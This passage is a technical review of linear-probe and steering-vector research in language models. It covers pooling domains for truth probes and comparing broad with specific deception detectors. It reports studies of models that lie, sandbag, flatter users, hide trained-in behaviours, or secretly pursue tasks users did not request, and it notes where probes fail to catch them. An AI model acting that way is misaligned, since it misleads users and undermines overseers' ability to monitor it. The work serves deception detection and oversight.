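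Bodin and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect filtering to work better. Suppose half the pool comes from the model's training data, and a filter keeps 80% of that half but only 10% of the rest. The error in the average then shrinks to $0.1/0.45$, or 22%, of its original size. This calculation assumes that filtering does not change the average of either half. The filter probably did change these averages on Llama. Bodin and colleagues suggest that it kept refusals and compliant answers whose activations were closer together. Any filter for off-target examples carries this risk, because the examples it keeps may be unusual in some other way.

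### Cleaning the activations

A team can also keep all the examples and try to remove irrelevant features from their activations. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with a sparse autoencoder. They kept the features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, set the others to zero, and computed the steering vector from the reconstructed activations.

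The experiments covered six behaviors on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts per behavior and four settings for the number of features kept (1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000). The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the behavior. For mean-difference vectors, the best of the four settings beat the original vector on five behaviors, including sycophancy (26% against 16%). However, picking the best setting after seeing the results overstates the benefit. Averaged over all four settings and six behaviors, cleaning raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points, or one prompt in 50. For vectors from linear probes, cleaning lowered the average by about 3 points.

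Zhao and colleagues then added the discarded features back at up to 12 times their normal strength, and success rates generally fell, though not steadily. Irrelevant features can therefore hurt steering when they are strong enough, but removing them had little effect, which suggests that averaging had already cancelled most of them. The formula predicts this for features that differ from pair to pair. A feature that consistently goes with the label, such as the wording of the honesty template, would not cancel, and this filter would keep it because it separates positive from negative examples so well.

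## Pooling many domains to train one truth probe

Averaging more examples from one dataset doesn't remove an incidental feature that accompanies the label throughout that dataset. But these features may differ between domains. Lies in the insider-trading pairs might all mention a deadline, while lies in the medical pairs might all be longer than the truths. Averaging over both domains weakens each feature, without any need for wrong labels or off-target examples. Researchers have tested this argument mostly on truth, by training one probe on many collections of true and false statements.

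### Averaging out separate confounds

Suppose a team pools $K$ domains of equal size. In domain $k$, an example with label $y = \pm 1$ has the activation

$$h = y\,a\,t + y\,b\,s_k + m_k + \text{noise}$$

The concept has the same direction $t$ and strength $a$ in every domain. Each domain $k$ also has its own confound, with direction $s_k$ and strength $b$, which always matches the label. The vector $m_k$ represents what all texts in domain $k$ share, such as their subject. The directions $t, s_1, \dots, s_K$ are mutually orthogonal, and half the examples in each domain are positive.

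The mean difference for one domain is $2(a\,t + b\,s_k)$. For the pooled dataset, it is the average of these:

$$v = 2\left[a\,t + \frac{b}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\right]$$

The concept keeps its full strength. Each confound shrinks to $b/K$, and $K$ perpendicular vectors of that length add up to one of length $b/\sqrt{K}$. Therefore

$$\cos(v, t) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/K}}$$

With $a = b = 1$, the cosine rises from 0.71 with one domain to 0.95 with ten, so the angle falls from 45 to 18 degrees. Random label flips could not reduce the angle, because they shrink the concept and the confound by the same factor.

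A confound of strength $c$ that all the domains share keeps that strength however many domains the team adds, so the cosine never exceeds $a/\sqrt{a^2 + c^2}$. Text probability may be such a confound. Obedience to instructions may be another if the prompts in every domain ask for honesty or for lies.

Averaging also fails if the domains share no concept direction. Suppose lying has a different direction in each of $K$ domains, $t_1$ for trades, $t_2$ for medicine and so on, all at right angles. The pooled direction is then a blend with a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{K}$ to each of them.

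| Domains pooled | Separate confounds: cosine with the concept | With an added shared confound, half as strong as the concept | No shared concept: cosine with each domain's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 41 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

A blend of directions can easily look like a general direction. With the original toy model's noise (a standard deviation of 0.5) and no confounds, a blend of seven directions has an AUROC of 0.86 on each of its seven domains but performs at chance on an eighth.

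Pooling can add a confound, because the vectors $m_k$ cancel in the mean difference only if every domain has the same share of positives. If two equally large domains have 80% and 20% positives, the mean difference contains $0.6\,(m_1 - m_2)$, and a text's domain becomes a clue to its label. Matched pairs prevent this, since both halves of a pair come from the same domain.

### Forty-one datasets and three new tasks

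*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made the case for pooling by testing how well probes trained on one dataset work on others. Earlier studies had often trained truth probes only on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues trained probes this way on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on eight datasets of other kinds, including trivia questions, news summaries and story endings. Logistic regression fell from 82% accuracy on TruthfulQA to 54% on the other datasets, and the mean difference method fell from 77% to 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

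They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained on the 41 datasets from 14 of those tasks and tested on the eight from the other three, the same eight as before. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the mean difference. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 65%. Accuracy generally rose as the number of training tasks grew from one to 14. With Mistral-7B, a stronger model, the mean difference reached 77% on the same test.

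More examples per dataset made hardly any difference, since 10 worked about as well as 800. The averaging argument suggests why. With $n$ pairs from each domain, the typical angle $\theta$ between the pooled direction and the concept satisfies

$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac{b^2}{K a^2} + \frac{V}{nK}$$

where $V$ is the variation between pairs, relative to the squared length of the concept's part. Adding domains shrinks both terms, while adding pairs within each domain shrinks only the second. With $a = b$ and $V = 50$, 10 pairs from each of 41 domains give an angle of about 21 degrees, whereas 32,800 pairs from a single domain leave it at 45. Liu and colleagues did use more labels than the figure of 10 suggests, because they also chose which parts of the model to read with 100 validation examples per dataset.

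*No Answer Needed* (2025) also found that more training data doesn't make up for a lack of variety. The paper uses a mean-difference direction to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. A direction trained on TriviaQA stayed near chance on math word problems no matter how many trivia questions were used.

Pooling only two datasets does not help much. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third. In nine comparisons, the pooled detector's AUROC was between 0.01 lower and 0.02 higher than the better single-dataset detector's. It usually beat the worse one by much more. For example, on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the detector trained on two other datasets together scored 0.68, while the detectors trained on each alone scored 0.66 and 0.55. As with Bodin and colleagues'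 refusal vectors, pooling mainly protected against choosing a poor source. These detectors were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the result may not carry over exactly to linear probes.

GPT-4's writing style could have inflated Liu and colleagues' results. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, they usually had GPT-4 write some, so a probe might have learned to recognize its style in the training tasks and relied on it in the test tasks. Their scores show little sign of this. The mean-difference probe averaged 72% on the four test datasets that come with their own wrong answers, and 69% on the four for which GPT-4 apparently wrote them.

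Liu and colleagues admit that their data may contain label noise, because a model's beliefs can differ from the facts. If the model believes a false statement, for example, the label "false" is wrong for a probe meant to detect the model's beliefs. They did not compare their data with a cleaned version, so the pooled probe's success does not show that these errors helped. The probe's performance rose with the number of training tasks, which suggests that variety helped instead.

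### Nearly perpendicular truth directions

A year later, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, and a language model judged each answer right or wrong. They trained logistic regression probes to predict this verdict from the answering model's activations. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between this group, biology and mathematics. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

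Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. So did a more elaborate detector that sends each input to one or more of 16 small networks. The best combination of the six other probes' directions also fell short, and they concluded that the seventh direction lies outside the space that the other six span. Training on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes. They argue that adding would have caused interference if the directions had overlapped.

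The last two findings would also appear if all the tasks shared a concept direction. In the pooled toy model, a task's own probe uses that task's confound $s_k$, which no combination of the other probes contains. The task's own probe therefore scores higher on that task than the others do, even when they contain the concept. The sum of the separate mean differences is $K$ times the pooled mean difference, whether or not the tasks share anything.

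Low cosines between domains do not rule out a shared direction. In the toy model, the cosine between two domains' mean differences is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.1 when the confounds are three times as strong as the concept. Pooling six such domains gives a direction with a cosine of 0.63 to the concept, and pooling 41 gives 0.91. Azizian and colleagues may have had too few tasks to see the benefit that Liu and colleagues saw.

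Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes appeared earlier, object to the ordinary cosine itself. It treats all dimensions equally, although activations in their data vary along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192. They weight it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and it can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. Suppose two probes each have weight 1 on a shared direction with variance 1, and weight 3 on a second direction with variance 0.01 that is different for each probe. Their ordinary cosine is 1/10, so they look nearly perpendicular, but their weighted cosine is 1/1.09, or 0.92, so they rank texts almost identically.

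Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted a probe's AUROC on the other dataset with $R^2 = 0.98$, compared with $R^2 = 0.56$ for the ordinary cosine. This undermines the inference that probes with a low ordinary cosine represent separate concepts. But a team can't use the weighted cosine to forecast transfer to a new domain, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that domain. The close fit is also unsurprising, because a probe should transfer well when its scores correlate with those of a nearly perfect probe.

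Azizian and colleagues' other geometric evidence came from sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the activation. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the chosen entries overlapped. But Lee, Seo and Lim found low overlap even within a single dataset (*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, 2026). When they repeated the selection on different portions of the same data, the sets of top 20 entries had only four in common. Many entries carry similar information, so the selection is partly due to chance.

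Lee and colleagues provide better evidence for separate directions. Their mean differences between factual and hallucinated text were orthogonal across three datasets, one of question answering and two of dialogue. Each dataset had thousands of examples, so sampling error cannot explain much of the orthogonality, though strong confounds in each dataset still could.

The two sides also use different labels. Azizian and colleagues label whether the model's own answer was correct, while Liu and colleagues label whether a given text is true. A model often represents its wrong answers as correct, so a probe for its errors may have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could well differ between trivia and arithmetic. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, distinguish the two kinds of label and study only given statements, but they too find limits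 on transfer.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." It ranked negated statements almost exactly backward in layers 4 to 10 but well in the middle layers. Even in a late layer, it did poorly on statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Even a probe trained on sums with three operations scored just 0.59 on such sums when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, and pooling domains cannot recover a truth direction that the activations barely contain.

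### The truthfulness spectrum

If a probe trained on one domain fails on another, there may be no general truth direction, or the training data may not have been enough to find it. Ying and colleagues argue for the second explanation, using a wider range of data. Their datasets cover definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical truths, with about 1,200 statements in each of the first four and 4,000 in the ethical set. They also used earlier tests of insider trading, role-played lies and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

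For the sycophantic lies, they first recorded Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers to science questions. They then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. In a lie, the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest case, the user favored the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell the two apart by detecting agreement.

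Probes trained on plain truth were close to chance on these lies and on the dataset where users expect falsehoods. But one logistic regression probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues infer from this that the model has a general truth direction that probes trained on narrow data did not find. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis holds that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one.

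The joint probe's scores alone cannot rule out that it blends separate directions from different domains. In the toy model, halving the noise raises the AUROC of the seven-direction blend from 0.86 to 0.98 on every included domain, even though the domains share no direction. The high transfer between kinds of plain truth is stronger evidence of a shared direction, because those probes were tested on domains they weren't trained on. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

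To look for general directions more carefully, Ying and colleagues used a procedure that removes directions one at a time:

1. Train a probe on all domains together.
2. Project its direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat.

The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next four also worked across domains. These results rule out each domain having only one truth direction, perpendicular to the others. If that were so, the first probe would blend those directions, and a second probe perpendicular to it would need a negative weight on at least one domain, where it would rank lies above truths. Each domain could still have several truth directions of its own, with each probe blending a different set.

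After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues trained further probes on one domain at a time. These probes still worked in their own domain but performed near chance in others. The direction each probe found could represent a narrow kind of truth or a confound in how that domain's statements were written. The researchers acknowledge that a language model wrote much of the data and may have introduced spurious features.

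Ying and colleagues also erased whatever predicted one kind of truth and then retrained the probes. Performance on the erased kind fell to chance. Probes trained on other domains still scored perfectly on their own data, but they stopped transferring to some domains while still transferring to others. This result fits neither a single truth direction, which would have disappeared from every domain, nor fully separate directions, which would have left the other domains unaffected. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared structure belonged to groups of three to six domains.

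How far a truth probe generalizes depends on the model as well as the data, so the same varied dataset can give different results in two versions of one model. Probes trained on four kinds of plain truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the version trained for chat.

### Detecting and steering with pooled directions

Ying and colleagues found that general truth directions steer worse than domain-specific ones. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from a benchmark that was not in the training data. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about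 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

These effects were small, and steering seldom helped when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. But the general direction was consistently harmful. It made both answers more likely, but raised the likelihood of the wrong one more. The domain-specific directions that worked did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely.

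The blend in the toy model behaves in much the same way. Suppose $t_1$ controls what the model says about trades, $t_2$ what it says about medicine, and so on. A unit-length blend of seven such directions then pushes only 0.38 units along each. A full push along $t_1$ requires a vector 2.6 times as long, which also pushes a combined 2.4 units along the other six directions. Detection avoids this problem because a text about trades varies along $t_1$ and adds only noise along the others. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which the probe combines domain-specific directions and only those directions affect what the model says.

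The test questions also favored the specific directions. The questions were all factual, and several of the specific directions came from datasets of facts, while the general direction had to cover sycophancy too. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Testing breadth would require steering with every direction in every domain, which might show that the general direction helps a little in many domains rather than a lot in one. The experiment does establish that a direction can work as a detector in more domains without being any better for steering, even in an ordinary domain.

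The method of fitting the direction may matter too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class. A small λ corrects strongly for the covariance, and a large one gives nearly the plain mean difference. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

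In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference. Ying and colleagues found their general direction by training probes, so it may have been a weak choice for steering. That cannot explain the whole gap between the general and specific directions, because they trained probes to find both. A pooled mean difference would have been a useful third direction to test.

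Disagreement between pairs from different domains is a less convincing explanation, even though Braun found that vectors steer better when the pairs agree. Agreement should fall when pooling works. In the pooled toy model with $a = b = 1$, going from one domain to ten moves the final vector closer to the concept but lowers its cosine with a domain's own difference from 1 to 0.74.

Some behaviors may not need pooling, because a vector built from one domain already transfers to others and leaves little to average out. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models to mention in their reasoning when the prompt contained a hint about the answer. In Gemma-3 12B, the only one of three models where steering worked reliably, a vector built from one type of hint worked about as well on the other types. Vectors also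 transferred between datasets. The test dataset made more difference, as steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one and 6 on another.

Whether mixed data gives a "more general" direction therefore depends on what the direction is used for. Pooling many domains has helped with detecting false statements, but directions from particular domains were better for steering toward truth in the most direct comparison so far.

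### Domains in the training set and new ones

Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe by cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth. The training data excluded the test examples but included other examples from every test domain. The probe's success on sycophantic lies therefore shows that one linear probe can cover sycophancy together with the other domains, but not that it would have caught sycophantic lies without training on any.

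The table shows how average accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiments changes on the same eight test datasets as the training data become more similar to them.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus the other datasets in the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including training examples from the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

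Logistic regression gains about 2 points of accuracy when training includes other datasets from the same task, and nearly 8 more when it also includes examples from the test dataset itself. A team that tested only on datasets included in training would expect 79% accuracy and get 69% on a new task. The mean difference changes little from row to row, probably because it fits each dataset less closely. It is somewhat less accurate on familiar data, but its accuracy there better predicts its accuracy elsewhere.

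Probes for malicious input show the same gap, though their scores are higher. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on a large pool of datasets, leaving out one at a time. AUROC was 0.998 on data like the training data. The best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets that contained both classes. Accuracy at a fixed threshold could be far worse, and all five types of probe scored below 3% on one left-out dataset.

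Average performance on held-out domains can also hide large differences between them. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) trained a detector of faulty reasoning steps on all but one dataset, and its AUROC on the held-out dataset ranged from 0.59 to 0.91 depending on which one was left out. The detector was more complex than a linear probe, so using a more flexible detector does not remove the problem. Holding out an entire kind of lie is closer to what a team would face in use than holding out one of several similar trivia datasets, which will overstate how well the probe generalizes. This matters when choosing between one broad deception probe and several narrow ones, because both depend on which kinds of lie the team has collected.

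Setting a threshold for a new domain is difficult too. Azizian and colleagues tried to make their probes accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers on a task missing from the training data. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious method for setting thresholds across several tasks cut the average to 9%, but the probes then recognized only 24% of correct answers, down from 52%.

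## One broad deception probe or several specific ones

A model can lie because its prompt tells it to, bluff when it does not know an answer, or hide an ability from an evaluator. People call all of these deception, but the model may represent each kind along its own direction. A single probe trained on all of them would then blend those directions, so it would work on the kinds in its training data and fail on others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes this case and advises developers to decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it.

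### Two thousand probes

The probes build on the honesty template of Zou and colleagues, in which the same factual statement follows either an honest or a dishonest prompt. Logistic regression then predicts from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. It uses only the beginning of the statement ("The blue whale is the...") because the last five tokens could reveal whether the statement is true.

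Natarajan and colleagues varied the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens they averaged over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. It also wrote 34 rewordings of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven control pairs about non-deceptive behavior, such as joking. The 12 sets of facts ranged from simple comparisons to chains of inference.

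They trained 2,000 probes on different combinations of these choices and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They did this on Gemma-2-9B and repeated it on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. A contrast about joking makes a poor deception probe, so including the control pairs in the comparison would raise the prompt's share. But the facts varied widely too. One of the 12 sets contained only the chat template's tokens and no facts, yet the choice of facts explained very little.

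### Why the facts mattered so little

The design of the pairs accounts for much of this. Write the activation for fact $i$ under the honest (+) or dishonest (−) prompt as

$$h_i^{\pm} = p^{\pm} + f_i + e_i^{\pm}$$

where $p^{\pm}$ is the effect of the prompt, $f_i$ the effect of the fact, and $e_i^{\pm}$ whatever depends on the two together. The mean difference is

$$v_{\text{MD}} = (p^+ - p^-) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_i^+ - e_i^-\right)$$

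The facts cancel, so new facts can change only the last term. The difference $p^+ - p^-$ is the same in every pair and contains both the concept and the wording of the two prompts. The wording acts like the shared confound in the pooled toy model, so collecting more kinds of facts cannot average it out.

A team that wants variety in its 500 honesty pairs should therefore include different ways of being dishonest. Varying the topic of the lies, such as geography or whales, adds little if every pair uses the same instruction to lie. This advice goes beyond the experiment, though, because Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt pair. They showed that the contrast matters, but not that mixing contrasts helps.

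They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, and not content. The variance figures would look much the same if the probes detected the wording of an instruction. Their baseline, which used the standard honest-or-dishonest prompt pair, often flagged harmless fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, and the baseline flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies got it right. (Role-play causes enough trouble for such probes that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests it directly.)

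### A ceiling chosen after the fact

On ten deception test sets, the baseline had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which Natarajan and colleagues chose using 150 held-out examples from three of the test sets, reached 0.721. When they picked the best of the 16 deception-specific probes separately for each test set, the mean rose to 0.797.

This last figure is an upper bound, because they picked each winner by its score on the same data used to calculate the figure. A team monitoring a deployed model has to pick its probe before it knows which responses are deceptive. Picking the highest of 16 scores also inflates the figure by chance. The smallest test set has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, which gives an AUROC of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best would beat the average by about 0.13. The true inflation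 is smaller, since most of the test sets are larger and the probes make many of the same errors.

Almost a third of the gain came from one test set, in which the model lies about world knowledge under pressure. The best probe there raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. With an AUROC of 0.374, the baseline tended to score lies below truths, so reversing its sign alone would have given 0.626. There was almost no gain on a game in which the prompt tells the model to convince someone of a falsehood, where the baseline scored 0.984 and the best specific probe 0.985.

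To check the ceiling, Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so luck alone does not explain which probes won. But choosing a probe this way still requires labeled examples of the deception it is meant to catch.

In the synthetic check, the researchers prompted the model to produce deceptive and honest responses for each of the 16 kinds of deception, using different wording from the training prompts. They could then match a probe to a dataset by name alone. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the baseline on 12.

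So knowing the kind of deception in advance helps. Natarajan and colleagues say this confirms the ceiling is achievable, which seems too strong. The training and test prompts came from the same list of definitions, so "forgery" meant nearly the same thing in both. Real lies are unlikely to match a definition so neatly. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many unmatched probes also scored highly, probably because they share a general signal.

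A team that does not know what kind of lie to expect could run all 16 probes and investigate whenever one fires, but this would raise more false alarms. If each probe flags 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 15%. Fewer probes may be enough. When Natarajan and colleagues correlated the probes' scores, the 16 fell into four groups. The most tightly correlated group had six probes, with a correlation of about 0.85. At the same rate, four independent probes would together flag about 4% of honest responses.

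### Restricting the probe to persona directions

Another approach is to keep one probe but limit which directions it can use. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, find those directions by having the model play characters:

1. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B to answer the same ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and a default assistant.
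2. They averaged the activations for each character, which gave 16 vectors, and subtracted the overall mean.
3. They ran principal component analysis on these vectors and kept the top three components.
4. They projected an ordinary deception dataset onto the three components and trained a logistic regression probe on the resulting three numbers.

The probe's direction must then be a combination of the three components. If a confound in the training dataset is at right angles to all of them, the probe can't use it, however well it predicts the label. As in the original toy model, this should reduce accuracy somewhat on the training dataset, where the confound helps.

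Across five deception datasets, projection improved transfer for most combinations of training and test set, but some scores fell when a probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. A similar axis for sycophancy, built from characters such as a flatterer and a blunt advisor, also helped. The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them, and most of the improvement was in transfer between clusters.

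Mahadik and Skapars also built a joint axis from the deceptive and sycophantic characters and their honest counterparts. Probes that used this axis improved on many pairs of datasets across the two behaviors, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred worst. This is some evidence that mixing contrasts helps, which the comparison of separate prompt pairs could not provide. However, a team using one probe for both behaviors may not be able to tell whether it has detected deception or sycophancy.

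Adding more characters did not steadily improve the results. This may be because averaging removes incidental features only when they differ between characters, and a second spin doctor brings much the same ones as the first. All the deception questions also concerned omission, so the characters varied more than the kind of lie did.

The evidence comes from two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and from small test sets. Four of the five sycophancy sets have 30 or 40 test examples, and the fifth has 22. With 20 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the overall pattern of gains is more informative than any single gain.

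### Selecting components from one dataset

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used narrower training data. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset of role-played deception and tested them on three others. An ordinary probe scored 0.706 on a model's reports about a trade it had made on inside information, 0.874 on its answers to a direct question about the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

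They then searched the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations for a subset that transfers better. They used an oracle selection procedure, adding one component at a time and each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labeled examples from the test domain. The probe's weights still came only from role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on the reports and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained directly on those domains.

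The components that matter are not simply the ones that separate honest from deceptive responses best. Let $\delta_j$ be the gap between the class averages along component $j$ in the training domain, $\delta'_j$ the gap in the test domain, and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance within each class. If the components are uncorrelated within each class, a linear discriminant gives component $j$ a weight of $\delta_j/\sigma_j^2$, and the gap between the average scores in the test domain is

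$$\sum_j \frac{\delta_j\,\delta'_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

A component helps only if both gaps have the same sign. If the signs differ, it does harm, and larger gaps do more harm. This fits the failure of two simpler selection rules. Choosing the components that a role-play probe weights most heavily gave about the same transfer as the ordinary probe. Choosing those that a probe trained on the test domain weights most heavily gave a below-chance score on sandbagging.

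Yoo and Skapars selected components without using labels from the test domain. For each component, they showed a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. The language model described the contrast and rated how well it should carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs.

| Training input | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
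|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Oracle that sees test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing components from descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the oracle on the reports and 25% on sandbagging. Keeping the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both, so having fewer components does not explain the gain.

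The result suggests that narrow data can already contain a general deception signal, and that the difficulty is separating it from everything else that predicts the label. Adding domains is one way to separate them, and here the language model did part of this using its general knowledge of which contrasts are specific to role-play. The study covers one model, one training set and three test sets, and the ordinary probe already scored too well on one of those (the direct question) to leave much room for improvement. The oracle's scores show only that a good subset exists, since a team couldn't run the oracle's search without labeled lies from the new domain.

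### Broad training sets

If one narrow dataset is enough in principle, a large and varied one might make specific probes unnecessary. An early attempt was discouraging. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retrained the usual honest-or-dishonest probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. The median balanced accuracy across models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest responses.)

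Cooney and colleagues also found that probes lose much of their accuracy when the lying comes from training rather than from a prompt. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide some behavior, such as inventing citations, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew about it. The standard probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. A probe trained on the model's answers to the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so part of the drop came from poorly placed thresholds, and the second probe did better mostly because its threshold was better placed.

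The strongest evidence for a broad probe comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, trained one probe on all of them, and tested it in settings unlike any of the 28. In one test, AI agents secretly worked on a task the user had not requested. The best probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.987, outperforming language models that read the agents' actions.

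They also tested seven kinds of fine-tuned models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. A broad probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, just over 0.8 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. But asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

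Hollinsworth and colleagues made most of the data by taking existing conversations with honest or deceptive answers and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a reply of "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be a lie, depending on the earlier answer, so a probe can't detect lies from the word alone. At test time, they appended a similar question and subtracted the probe's score for one reply from its score for the other. This cancels any part of the score that depends only on the conversation, much as matched training pairs cancel a shared topic. The follow-up question also turns many kinds of deception into one kind, a false answer about what the model just did, which may be why one probe could cover so many.

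These transcripts are very mixed but hardly noisy, with an estimated 0.74% of labels wrong, so the probes' success is not evidence for leaving errors in. The mixture may not explain much of that success either. To separate variety from quantity, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes on fixed numbers of transcripts drawn from 1 to 28 families. With 6,000 transcripts, using more families sometimes raised the average AUROC, mainly compared with using only one, but by at most 0.05. With 15,000, the number of families changed it by at most 0.015, and with 39,000 by at most 0.005. Adding transcripts kept improving the probes up to the full dataset.

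This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose truth probes improved with more tasks but barely improved with more examples per task. The two results may be compatible because 19 of the 28 families use the same recipe, the added question, so changing the family mostly changes the subject of the conversation and keeps the contrast. That kind of variety also did little for Natarajan and colleagues. A fairer test of variety would hold the number of transcripts fixed and vary the number of recipes.

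The results on the broad dataset leave open whether deception has a single direction. On held-out transcripts from the same 28 families, linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925, while a small transformer that read several layers and tokens reached 0.998. The transformer therefore used information that one direction at one position did not capture. On the agents' hidden tasks, however, an average of six linear probes from different layers came within 0.05 of the best probe on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the average scored 0.89 and the best probe scored 0.98.

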